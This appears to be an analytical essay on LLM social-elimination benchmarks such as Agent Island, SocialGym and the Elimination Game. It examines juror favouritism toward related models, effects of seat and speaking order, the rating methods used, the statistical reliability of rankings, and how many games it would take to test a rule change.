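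In an otherwise even final with five jurors, replacing one neutral juror with one from a finalist's own provider would raise that finalist's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. The advantage is small in one game, but it makes a model's results depend partly on which other models are playing, and Agent Island's ratings don't adjust for this.

The regression adjusts for the popularity of each provider but not of each finalist. OpenAI's models range from GPT-5.5, which won 68 of 152 games, to o4-mini, which won none of 30. Murphy also dropped some models from the pool over time. If the strongest OpenAI finalists happened to face juries with more OpenAI models, some of the 15.7 points would reflect those finalists' strength rather than favouritism. Comparing only jurors in the same final would solve this, because they all heard the same two speeches.

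*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple measure of how much judges favoured their own model family mostly reflected the quality of the answers. Models from four open-weight families judged pairs of answers, and the simple measure gave Qwen a preference of 16 points and Yi none. When the researchers compared different judges on answers from the same family, Qwen and Yi each had a preference of 7.6 points. Murphy's regression largely avoids this problem by adjusting for each provider's average popularity, but it doesn't adjust for differences within a provider.

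### Can jurors recognize a relative's writing?

Models seem to be poor at identifying which model wrote a text when asked directly. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models texts of about 100 or 500 words, written by the same ten models, and asked them to pick each text's author from a list of the ten. They were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. For the longer texts, 97.7 percent of their guesses were GPT or Claude models, though those models had written only 40 percent of the texts.

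In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with those two families. Reputation could therefore still affect an anonymous game if a juror wrongly attributes a polished speech to GPT. But other tests have had different results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which some models recognized their own text better than chance, and one in which models chose the answer they judged best.

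A juror may also respond to familiar text without being able to name its author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models predict the next word more confidently after reading their own text than after reading another model's. This remained true when every model wrote as a pirate or a scientist, so giving all players the same persona would probably not hide the difference. However, the result concerns a model's own text, and Agent Island never seats the same model twice in a game, so its jurors can favour only related models.

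Awuni and colleagues studied how judges treat other models from the same family, and no judge saw its own answers. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Text from a related model was also about twice as predictable to the judge per token (a word or part of a word). Accounting for predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61 percent. A broad measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict the judges' choices, but it would miss details such as lists or hedging.

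Models can show this kind of favouritism even when names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight anonymous answers to each. The researchers told the models not to guess who had written each answer. Each model still favoured its own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other models did. When the researchers showed the names for 200 of the questions, the preference weakened by 0.09 positions.

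*UDA* (2025) cites earlier work that found a similar pattern in large models, which favoured their own answers less when they saw real names, while smaller models favoured theirs more. So revealing names could increase or reduce favouritism, depending on which models are playing.

Models do not always favour members of their own family either. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect for any of its three answer-writing models, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Sarvam families. Llama did show a preference in Awuni and colleagues' study, although that preference was the smallest of the four, so the method or the model version may matter as much as the family.

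### Similar arguments and earlier alliances

Two models with similar training may also share standards for good play. A juror that favours fixed rules will favour a finalist who talks about them, whatever the wording. This would be hard to distinguish from a preference for familiar text, because an argument's predictability to a model depends partly on whether the model would have made the same argument. To check whether related models' answers were simply better, Awuni and colleagues added human judgments of quality to their analysis, and the family effect did not shrink. This is evidence against higher quality as the explanation, but related models could still share standards that people don't.

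Players can also lose votes because their wording is similar. In the Agent Island log, FDDZ voted against ZJLW, citing QSZX's point that XTFR and PXBB had made matching pitches. PXBB later told the jury that FDDZ had treated "structurally indistinguishable pitches" as evidence of a bloc. By round 3, XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW were all promising "guardrails" and praising auditable or falsifiable standards. The three models may have come from the same company, but they had also talked in private and could have picked up each other's vocabulary. Murphy's excerpts omit the models' identities, so readers cannot tell from the log which explanation is right.

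The remaining explanation is earlier alliances. A juror may vote for a finalist because the two protected each other before the juror left. If models from the same provider ally more easily with each other, the final vote would show a same-provider preference even if the speeches had no effect. Murphy's regression does not include private chats, promises or earlier votes, so it cannot rule this out.

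However, the judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment had no history with the writers, and their average preference of 6.7 points is close to Agent Island's 8.3. A preference of that size can therefore arise without alliances. The explanation that models favour familiar text has the most direct support, but the evidence comes from judging answers to ordinary prompts. In Ansari and colleagues' study, models' preference for their own work was only about half as large in simulated conversations with patients as in single answers, so it may also be weaker in a long game.

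### Tests that would separate the explanations

The easiest test would use Murphy's published logs. Researchers could show the final speeches to models that had not played, and so had no alliances or conflicts with the finalists, and ask them to choose a winner. A neutral model could then rewrite the speeches in one style for a second set of outside jurors to vote on. To test whether style matters from the first round, researchers could run new games in which a program rewrites every message before anyone reads it.

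| Test | If familiar wording causes the preference | If similar arguments cause it | If earlier alliances cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside jurors read the original speeches | It remains | It remains | It disappears |
| Outside jurors read rewritten speeches | It disappears | It remains | It disappears |
| New games with every message rewritten | It disappears | It remains | It remains, unless style led to the alliances |

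The rewriting model should come from a provider with no player in the game, because otherwise every speech may sound like that provider's model. Researchers should also check that the rewriting keeps each promise and target intact. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies writing style as a factor that can help reduce models' preference for their own answers, so the method has some chance of working.

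Revealing the names in half the games would measure the effect of the labels. Del Giudice and colleagues' results suggest same-provider preference would grow, while Ansari and colleagues' suggest it would barely change. Adding games with shuffled names would show whether jurors respond to the label or to the actual maker.

These tests need many games. Murphy's interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference between two sets of finals, each as large as the original, would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. A comparison of that size would be enough to detect an 8-point preference disappearing completely, but it could easily miss a drop to 4 points.

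## Do seating and speaking order change who survives?

Even when its name is hidden, a model still has a place in the player list and a turn to speak. In hidden-role games, speaking first or last measurably changes how well a player does. Elimination games may have similar effects, but none of the five projects has published elimination rates by seat or speaking turn, so most of the evidence comes from related games.

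### How a seat can affect a vote

A seat is only an entry in the program's player list. It can affect survival through the player's label, when the player speaks, and where its name appears in the lists that other models read before voting. If P1 survived unusually often in lechmazur's Elimination Game, any of the three could be the cause.

Speaking order changes the conversation. *When Order Matters* (2026), a paper on debates between language models, distinguishes this effect from position bias, in which a model's judgment depends on the order of information in a fixed text. The first speaker can name a target before anyone else but has to choose without hearing the others. The last speaker can answer everyone, and nobody can reply before the vote.

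The order of names matters if models favour some positions in a list. Mini-Mafia's voting prompt, for example, lists the candidates and asks for a name. Suppose six players remain, and each voter picks the first legal name on its list 30 percent of the time instead of 20. If everyone reads the same list, the first player on it receives an average of 1.5 votes instead of one. Shuffling the list separately for each voter would spread the extra votes evenly.

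A player's label could have a similar effect if models treat P1 as a leader or pick the lowest number. In Mini-Mafia, first names shift win rates slightly.

Seats seem to matter to people too. *Center of Inattention*, by Raghubir and Valenzuela, studied *The Weakest Link*, a quiz show in which eight contestants stand in a semicircle and vote one another off. It argues that people expect important people to be in the middle and so overlook the mistakes of whoever stands there. *Mind where you sit* (Jarrett, 2006) reports that contestants in the two central positions won nine of 20 episodes, or 45 percent, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The sample is small, and the effect may not carry over to a model that reads a list of names instead of seeing a semicircle.

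### Speaking first

The best evidence on first speakers comes from thousands of games of Mafia that Huang and Xiao (2026) ran for *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*. In Mafia, a hidden minority removes one citizen each night, and every day all the players talk and vote someone out. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every seat in nearly all the games. In one version, players spoke in turn around a circle, and the program drew the starting seat and direction at random each day.

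The players voted out the first speaker 1.66 times as often as they would have if position made no difference. When everyone wrote their statements at the same time, the ratio was 1.00 for whichever player the program listed first. Huang and Xiao describe their results on behaviour as associations, but the starting seat was random, so the higher rate is hard to explain by anything other than position.

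The first speaker may suffer because the next speaker has no one else to react to. Later statements named the first speaker 49 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when everyone wrote at once. The ratio was higher for citizens (1.72) than for the mafia (1.25), so the disadvantage of speaking first depended on a player's hidden role.

Naming a target first was not especially effective either. When the day opened with an accusation, later speakers mentioned the target more often than in the simultaneous games (84 versus 62 percent), but a smaller share of the votes went to that target (34 versus 43 percent).

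Nobody has measured whether the ratio of 1.66 holds in the first round of Agent Island. If it did, the first of the seven players to pitch would be eliminated 24 percent of the time, and each of the others 13 percent.

### Speaking last

In their 14,000 games of Mini-Mafia with a random speaking order, Costa and Vicente found that the mafioso and the detective each did better when they spoke last. The last column of the table follows from the other two, because each of the three players should speak last in about a third of the games.

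| Player | Team's win rate overall | When this player speaks last | In the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafioso | 35.4% | 41.5% | 32.4% |
| Detective | 64.6% | 71.7% | 61.0% |
| Villager | 64.6% | 63.6% | 65.1% |

Costa and Vicente report last-speaker advantages of 6.0 points for the mafioso and 7.1 for the detective, but the average they use for comparison includes the last-speaker games. Compared with only the other games, the advantages are about 9 and 11 points.

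In one game, for example, the detective correctly accused the mafioso, who then used the final message to accuse the detective. The villager voted against the detective. It was the only game in 100 that Llama 3.1 8B won as the mafioso against Grok 3 Mini.

The result is different in the Impostor Game, where three players share a secret word and a fourth, the impostor, has a related one. The players describe their words, then vote on who the impostor is. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* analysed 90,720 games with a random speaking order. Speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.64). This is a little surprising, because late speakers have heard more clues about the shared word.

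Hidden roles change how a turn can influence the vote, so the effect of speaking last could differ in size and even direction between Mini-Mafia and an elimination game. In Mini-Mafia, an unanswered accusation can settle the vote because the villager has to decide whom to believe. An elimination game has no secret enemy to expose, and the last speaker may only be able to move votes between players who are all openly trying to win.

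Experiments without hidden roles suggest that groups may be more likely to accept proposals from later speakers. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), three models planned a trip together. When their preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. When their preferences agreed, speaking order made no significant difference. Players choosing whom to eliminate also have conflicting preferences, but the trip planners did not have to remove anyone.

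Speaking first can also give away information without affecting the result. In *CalBench* (2026), where models schedule meetings, first speakers scored about 25 percent higher on a measure of exposed private information, but their scheduling costs did not differ significantly.

Longer discussion may reduce the effect of speaking order. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that the first speaker's politics shifted the other models' attitudes early in a debate, but the differences had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. In the Elimination Game, players speak publicly only once per round, though they can reply in private.

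### Safeguards and their limits

Agent Island redraws the order of chats and pitches each round and draws a new order for the final speeches. The Elimination Game also redraws its conversation order each round, according to its developer, but players keep their numbers for the whole game.

The developer compared average finishing positions by seat and at first found no significant difference. With more games, P1 seemed to do better than P8, but the evidence is weak without published figures. If the difference is real, the label or the order of names is a more likely cause than speaking order, because speaking order changes every round.

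SocialGym shuffles the seats before each game. Its software lets players speak simultaneously, in random order, or in seat order (the default), but SocialGym does not specify which setting Survivor and Dead Last use. In seat order, every discussion starts from the top of the list, so the same player would speak first in every round until it left the game.

That would matter if speaking first were as costly as in Huang and Xiao's games. A player that always spoke first would survive from six players to the last three with probability

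(1 − 1.66/6)(1 − 1.66/5)(1 − 1.66/4) ≈ 0.28.

The average player has a 50 percent chance of surviving. Redrawing the speaking order each round would give every player that same chance at the start of the game. Having everyone write at the same time would remove the speaking order, but players could not reply to one another within a round.

He and colleagues checked whether seats affected their ratings. They rated the ten models separately on results from the first and second halves of the player list, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Random halves of the data would agree about equally well, at roughly 0.94 according to the paper's reliability figures.

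The check pools all 18 competitive games, and Survivor and Dead Last make up only 6 percent of the episodes, so it does not rule out seat effects in Survivor. A similar check on those two games alone could hardly separate a seat effect from noise, because even random halves of their data would correlate at only about 0.38.

A high correlation also cannot rule out an advantage that every model shares. If late seats raised all ten models' ratings equally, the two rankings would still match perfectly.

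### Using the seating order to coordinate votes

Players can also use the order deliberately. *Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026) proposes a voting strategy for *The Traitors*, a television game in which a majority called the Faithful try to find a few hidden Traitors. Each player votes for the next surviving player in an agreed order, and the last player votes for the first.

The five remaining players agree that P1 will vote for P2, P2 for P3, P3 for P4, P4 for P5 and P5 for P1. Each player receives one vote, and a random draw breaks the tie, so each has a 20 percent chance of being eliminated. The table also shows what happens if P1 breaks the agreement and votes for P3.

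| Player | Agreed target | Votes received if everyone complies | Votes received if P1 votes for P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P2 | 1 | 1 |
| P2 | P3 | 1 | 0 |
| P3 | P4 | 1 | 2 |
| P4 | P5 | 1 | 1 |
| P5 | P1 | 1 | 1 |

P1's switch guarantees that P3 is eliminated and cuts P1's own risk from 20 percent to zero. In *The Traitors*, votes are public, so the other players can see that P1 broke the agreement and can vote against P1 the next day. Knight proved that this threat deters cheating while the Faithful outnumber the Traitors by more than two. Once the margin is two or fewer, punishment comes too late, and the Faithful should vote at random. With three Traitors who vote together, this strategy makes the Faithful about four times as likely to win as they would be if they voted at random throughout. These results come from calculations and simulations, not from games between language models.

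The strategy would be much less stable in Agent Island or the Elimination Game, where ballots are secret. The other players would see only that P3 had left, which the random draw could also have caused. Every player would have a reason to cheat and a good chance of going undetected.

Hiding the seats wouldn't prevent this coordination, because players can use any order they all know. Knight suggests alphabetical order, which players could also apply to Agent Island's random codes. *The FixedOrder protocol*, a guide to the software behind the paper, explains that players skip anyone who has left.

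Other rules based on the order are far less fair. Knight also considers having the Faithful all vote for the first surviving player. In an eight-player elimination game, a group following that rule would remove P1, then P2, and so on, leaving P7 and P8 in the final. Models might end up doing this without agreeing to it if undecided players tended to choose the lowest number. That would hurt P1, but the slight evidence from the Elimination Game suggests the opposite.

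### Measuring the effect by rotating seats

Shuffling gives each model a similar mix of seats over many games. Each SocialGym model played 54 games of Survivor, so it should have had the first seat about nine times, with a typical range of four to 14. If that seat lowered the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, five extra games there would reduce a model's expected wins by 0.5 and its win rate by about 0.9 percentage points.

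In a single game, however, the full 10-point disadvantage falls on one player. A model with few games may not have enough good draws to balance the bad ones. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, played only one game of Agent Island.

Random speaking orders also let researchers measure the effect from existing logs. If speaking order made no difference, the first player to pitch would leave in about 143 of the 999 opening rounds that Murphy published, give or take 11. With Huang and Xiao's ratio, the figure would be about 237, a difference large enough to be obvious in those logs.

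Rotation gives a cleaner comparison because the same models take every turn. *AI Tour Meeting* did this by running each meeting three times, so that each participant spoke first, second and third once. For four players, a good schedule would be:

| Game | Speaks first | Speaks second | Speaks third | Speaks last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
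| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Across the four games, each model speaks once in each position and once directly after each of the other models. If the order instead shifted by one place each game, B would speak right after A in three of the four games, and an effect of following A could look like a weakness of B. The schedule is fully balanced only in the first round, because each elimination changes the order.

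With eight players, a schedule like this takes eight games. Trying every order, as the political debate study did with its three speakers, would take 40,320 games. Replays with nothing changed often produce a different winner, so researchers would have to repeat the eight games many times with different line-ups. They should also keep the labels and the order of names fixed while rotating the speaking turns, then vary the labels and the order of names in separate sets of games.

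## What does a rating from these games measure?

A rating estimates how well a model does against the other models in its pool, under one set of rules and one definition of doing well. A change in any of these can change the rating, even if the model stays the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks fourth of 24 in the Elimination Game's spring 2025 table and 28th of 49 in Agent Island, probably because Agent Island's pool has many newer models.

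### Three rating models

Agent Island uses a Plackett–Luce model. Each model i has a skill λᵢ, and its chance of winning a game is its share of the total skill at the table:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

The sum covers all seven players. Murphy fitted this formula to 999 games between 49 models. These still appear to be the latest published results. GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. If these two played against each other and five models of skill 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/13.74 of the games, or 41 percent, and GPT-5.2 would win 23 percent.

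Between the two models, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a winning probability of 5.64/(5.64 + 3.10), or 0.645. Murphy averages over the uncertainty in both skill estimates and gets 0.644. Agent Island has no two-player games, so this means GPT-5.5 wins about 64 percent of the games that one of the two wins.

Murphy's method starts every model at an expected skill of 1 and adjusts it with each result. The estimate comes out close to

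(1 + wins) / (1 + Σ 1/S)

where S is the total skill at the table, and the sum covers every game the model played. A game against strong players has a large S and adds little to the denominator, so losing it costs little.

GPT-5.4 Pro lost its only game but has a published rating of 0.89. This ranks it 20th, eight places above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which won 22 of 289 games. The formula gives the same rating, 1/(1 + 1/8), if the total skill at that table was about 8. The ranks are misleading without the 95 percent intervals, which run from 0.02 to 3.35 for GPT-5.4 Pro and from 0.35 to 0.95 for Claude.

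The Elimination Game uses TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games. TrueSkill gives each model a mean skill and a standard deviation for the uncertainty in that mean. It assumes that each player performs at its skill level, with some random variation, and that players finish in order of performance. After each game, players who finished higher than expected gain rating and the others lose some. The final ratings can depend on the order in which the games are processed, which is presumably why lechmazur combines several passes through them in random order.

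SocialGym uses a Bradley–Terry model, which compares two players at a time. He and colleagues take every pair of players in a game and count the one with the higher score as the winner, or give each half a win if they tie. A six-player game yields 15 such comparisons. The program then looks for the ratings R that best fit all the comparisons under the formula

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

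The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, with an average of 1000. On Survivor and Dead Last together, GPT-5-mini is rated 1110 and GPT-4o 1013. The 97-point gap implies that GPT-5-mini outscores GPT-4o in 64 percent of the games they share, counting ties as half. The percentage for GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.2 is also 64, but the two percentages measure different things, because a player can outscore another without winning the game.

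The three formulas are closely related. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes Plackett–Luce as a generalization of Bradley–Terry, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) notes that TrueSkill has similar foundations. The benchmarks differ more in which results they enter into the formulas.

### Scoring places or counting wins

Suppose model A always finishes second of eight, while model B finishes first in half its games and last in the other half. One benchmark scores places in equal steps from 1 for first to 0 for last, and another counts only wins.

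| Scoring | A | B | Average player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, from 1 down to 0 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of games won | 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

A is far better by the first measure but worthless by the second. If the two always played at the same table, each would finish ahead in half the games.

Both measures can be reasonable. Scoring places rewards survival, while counting wins rewards only the ability to win the final. A might be a player that others don't mind keeping but juries don't want to choose. TrueSkill would rate A above B, and Agent Island's method would put A near the bottom. lechmazur also charts how often each model finishes in each place, so readers can recognize a model like A or B.

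SocialGym's pairwise scores record which player earned more points but not how many more. Suppose the three survivors in Dead Last agree to split the points 34, 33 and 33. The player with 34 beats all five others. Each of the other two survivors beats the three eliminated players, ties with one survivor and loses to the other, for a total of 3.5 wins. A split of 98, 1 and 1 would give the same result. The survivors failed to agree in 60 percent of games with discussion. When that happens, all six players presumably score zero, so all 15 comparisons are ties. These ties pull the ratings together, so the Dead Last ratings partly reflect whether a model's games end in agreement.

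Lanctot and colleagues use a made-up pentathlon to show that the choice of method can also decide who comes first. Competitor C finishes ahead of A in most of the five events, and ahead of B in most of them. Elo still gives A and C the same rating, and counting first places also ties them. C would win under a method that selects the competitor who beats every other one head to head.

Counting only wins also discards most of the information in a game. Seven players can finish in 5,040 different orders, but recording only the winner distinguishes just seven outcomes. Murphy chose this scoring to create a winner-take-all game and acknowledges that identifying each model's skill takes longer as a result.

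The same kind of model can use the whole finishing order. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* compares this to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. For three players, the chance that A finishes first, B second and C third is

λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B + λ_C) × λ_B/(λ_B + λ_C)

Murphy's logs record every elimination, so a researcher could rate all 49 models on their finishing order without running new games. This would show how much the ranking depends on the scoring, but the models might have played differently if they had known that places counted. A player trying only to win may take risks that lower its average place.

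### How much of a result is luck

When He and colleagues replayed Survivor games without changing anything, the winner differed 73 percent of the time. If all six players had an equal chance of winning, the winner would differ five times out of six, or 83 percent of the time. The line-up therefore has some influence on who wins, but not much. The winner would also differ 73 percent of the time if one player won 46 percent of games and the other five won about 11 percent each.

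If the figure comes from all 90 line-ups in the experiment, its margin of error is about 9 points, so 83 percent is just outside the plausible range.

A rating averages over many games, so it should be more stable than a single winner. He and colleagues tested this with split-half reliability. They randomly split the games into two halves, rated the models on each half, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. They repeated this with different random splits and adjusted the typical result upward, since each half has only half the data. The 18 competitive games together scored 0.97. Survivor and Dead Last together scored 0.55, the lowest of SocialGym's five game families.

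By the standard formula for extending a test, raising the reliability from 0.55 to 0.90 would take about seven times as many games, or roughly 1,800 games of Survivor and Dead Last instead of 240.

The low score also reflects which models played. He and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini is well ahead in the two elimination games, but five of the other nine models are rated between 992 and 1000. A gap of 8 points means the higher-rated model outscores the other 51 percent of the time, so the order of these five is close to arbitrary. A pool with larger gaps between models would give a more reliable ranking from the same number of games.

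Small models also make more formatting errors, so a low rating can partly reflect trouble with the format. Each SocialGym player has to answer in a fixed format, and the program treats an unreadable reply as no action, which in a vote means abstaining. Across all 22 games, the program could not use 11.1 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's replies as written, compared with 0.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's. Most of the failures came from a card-trading game, and without it the figures fall to 5.9 and 0.05 percent.

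It is also unclear whether the elimination games measure anything that SocialGym's other games don't. He et al.'s rule of thumb is that a game family's ranking should correlate with the overall ranking at about the square root of the family's reliability if the two differ only by noise. The expected correlation for Survivor and Dead Last is 0.74, and the actual correlation is 0.85. Three other families, including the bluffing games, fall well below their expected values, which suggests that they measure something different. The elimination games show no such shortfall, although with ten models and so few games, a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

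Unpredictable games can still produce stable ratings. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) describes a benchmark based on a hidden-role game in which players try to identify a spy. Each of 598 games was played three times, and all three runs had the same winner in only 62 percent of them. Yet the Bradley–Terry ratings changed little, with a standard deviation of 161 points between models and 25 points between runs. Each model stayed in the same performance level across runs, and rankings changed only within levels.

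### Which differences are clear

GPT-5.5's lead in Agent Island is too large to be luck. It won 68 of 152 games, while an average player would have won about 22, give or take four. The 95 percent interval for its skill runs from 3.73 to 7.97. Murphy's model gives a probability of 99.8 percent that GPT-5.5 is more skilled than GPT-5.2.

Second place is much less certain. The probability that GPT-5.2 is more skilled than GPT-5.3-codex, which ranks third with 2.86, is only 66 percent. But under Murphy's model, GPT-5.3-codex is almost certainly more skilled than Kimi K2.5, which ranks 23rd, and a version of DeepSeek R1 that ranks 42nd. Its expected win rates against them are 78 percent and 92 percent.

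The ratings in lechmazur's spring 2025 table barely distinguish first place from second. GPT-4.5 Preview leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning by 0.01, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.4. But GPT-4.5 Preview's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash, in last place, is more than nine standard deviations.

So both benchmarks can separate strong models from weak ones, but they often can't separate models ranked next to each other. A model may therefore move up two places after a rule change even if the change had no effect.

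### Does one number hold at every table?

All three rating models assume that one number describes a language model regardless of its opponents. He and colleagues tested this for SocialGym by rating each model separately against the top three, middle four and bottom three models. The ratings changed by only 8 points on average. They also sorted each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups, and in 21 of 25 cases the model's win rate was within 2 percentage points of what its overall rating predicted.

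This is good evidence that SocialGym's overall ratings don't depend on whether a model faced strong or weak opponents. But 94 percent of the games used to calculate those ratings were not elimination games. Opponents could also affect ratings for reasons other than strength, such as who made them.

The preference of Agent Island's jurors for finalists from their own provider is an effect of this kind. Under the Plackett–Luce model, GPT-5.5's chance of winning is 1.8 times GPT-5.2's, whoever else is playing. In a final between two equally popular models, A and B, from different providers, A wins half the time if none of the five jurors comes from either provider. If three jurors come from A's provider, and each is 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for A, then A wins 59 percent of the time. A's skill is the same in both finals, so one skill number cannot predict both results.

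Murphy acknowledges that these votes call the scoring model into question. One solution would be to add a term for related players:

P(i wins) = λᵢe^(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ λⱼe^(βsⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the number of other players from i's company, and β measures how much each of them helps i. With β at zero, this is the original formula. A researcher could estimate β from the existing 999 games. The new skill estimates would describe how each model does without other models from its company in the game, although β would also include any other effect of playing with those models, such as easier alliances.

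The mix of models in the pool can distort ratings even without favouritism. Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent, and A beats C 90 percent. If the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63 percent of the time, because most of the data comes from games against B. Agent Island has no exact copies, but 11 of its 49 models come from OpenAI, and some of them may play alike.

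A single number also fails to predict who wins when three models beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts that each pair is evenly matched. Nobody has published a search for such circles in an elimination game.

A model's rating may not carry over to a game with different rules either. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play five simple games from economics against one another. Llama 3.3 70B did best in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but came second to last in Chicken, where each player can swerve or risk a crash. Granite 4.1 3B, one of the smallest models, came first in Chicken and in a sealed-bid auction, and size correlated only weakly with performance.

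### How to test a rule

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Agent Island's results would change if past votes, rather than a random draw, broke ties. The researcher lists line-ups with fixed seats, then plays each one twice under the old rule, as a control, and once under the new one.

Comparing each model's win rate under the two rules is more informative than counting how often the winner changes. In the Survivor example where one favourite wins 46 percent of games, the winner changes in 73 percent of replays even when the rules stay the same. If a new rule made a different player the favourite, that figure would rise only to 85 percent.

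For a model that wins a share p₁ of its games under the old rule and p₂ under the new one, the number of games needed under each rule is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.84 gives a two-sided test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. An average player in a seven-player game wins 14.3 percent of the time.

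| Win rate under the new rule | Rise | Independent games under each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 3 points | 2,310 |
| 19.3% | 5 points | 870 |
| 24.3% | 10 points | 240 |
| 34.3% | 20 points | 70 |

The model has to play in all of these games. No model in Agent Island has played more than 289, and even 289 games under each rule would be enough to detect only a rise of about 9 points or more. If the same seven models played in every game, 870 games under each rule would be enough to test all seven, but testing them separately raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 30 percent. A pool of 49 models would need about 6,100 games under each rule.

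Judging by He and colleagues' Survivor replays, pairing the games would cut the number of games required by at most about 12 percent for a typical model, because knowing who won the first game helps only slightly in predicting who wins the second. The main benefit of pairing is that it tests both rules with the same opponents and seats.

Many rules affect only some games. If ties occur in 30 percent of games and a new tie-break rule raises a model's win rate by 5 points in those games, its overall win rate rises by 1.5 points, and detecting that would take about 8,900 games under each rule. Saving each game at its first tie and playing it to the end under both rules would need fewer games, but it would miss any effect that knowing the rule has on how models vote before a tie.

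Researchers can measure votes instead of winners. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests models in games that mix cooperation and competition, reports that the standard error of its behaviour rates falls below one percentage point after about 30 games. After the same number of games, a win rate of one in seven still has a standard error of more than 6 points. An Agent Island game has 25 elimination ballots, so rates of betrayal or bloc voting should become precise after fewer games than win rates. But the ballots in a game influence one another, so the analysis has to treat the whole game as one observation.

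The last step is to rate the models separately under each rule and compare the rankings. Suppose the two rankings correlate at 0.50. With a reliability of 0.55, as in Survivor and Dead Last, two tournaments under the same rule would correlate at only about 0.55, so a correlation of 0.50 would be no evidence that the rule changed the ranking. With a reliability of 0.97, the same correlation would be strong evidence. A rule change can also have a large effect while barely changing the ranking. When He and colleagues removed discussion from Werewolves, the order of the models stayed nearly the same, but the gap between the best and worst shrank from 725 points to 232.

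Researchers testing the effect of a rule should fix the number of games in advance, because checking repeatedly and stopping as soon as a difference appears would produce more false alarms than the planned 5 percent. Leaderboards can save money by stopping early. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that schedules fewer matches between two models once there is strong enough evidence of which is better. In a suite of ten games, this cut the number of games played by about 62 percent.

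Cost is not a serious obstacle. In a funding proposal, Murphy estimated that a five-player game between leading models costs about $0.67. At that price, 870 games under each of two rules would cost about $1,170. With seven players, the total would be $2,400 or more because each game has about twice as many player turns.
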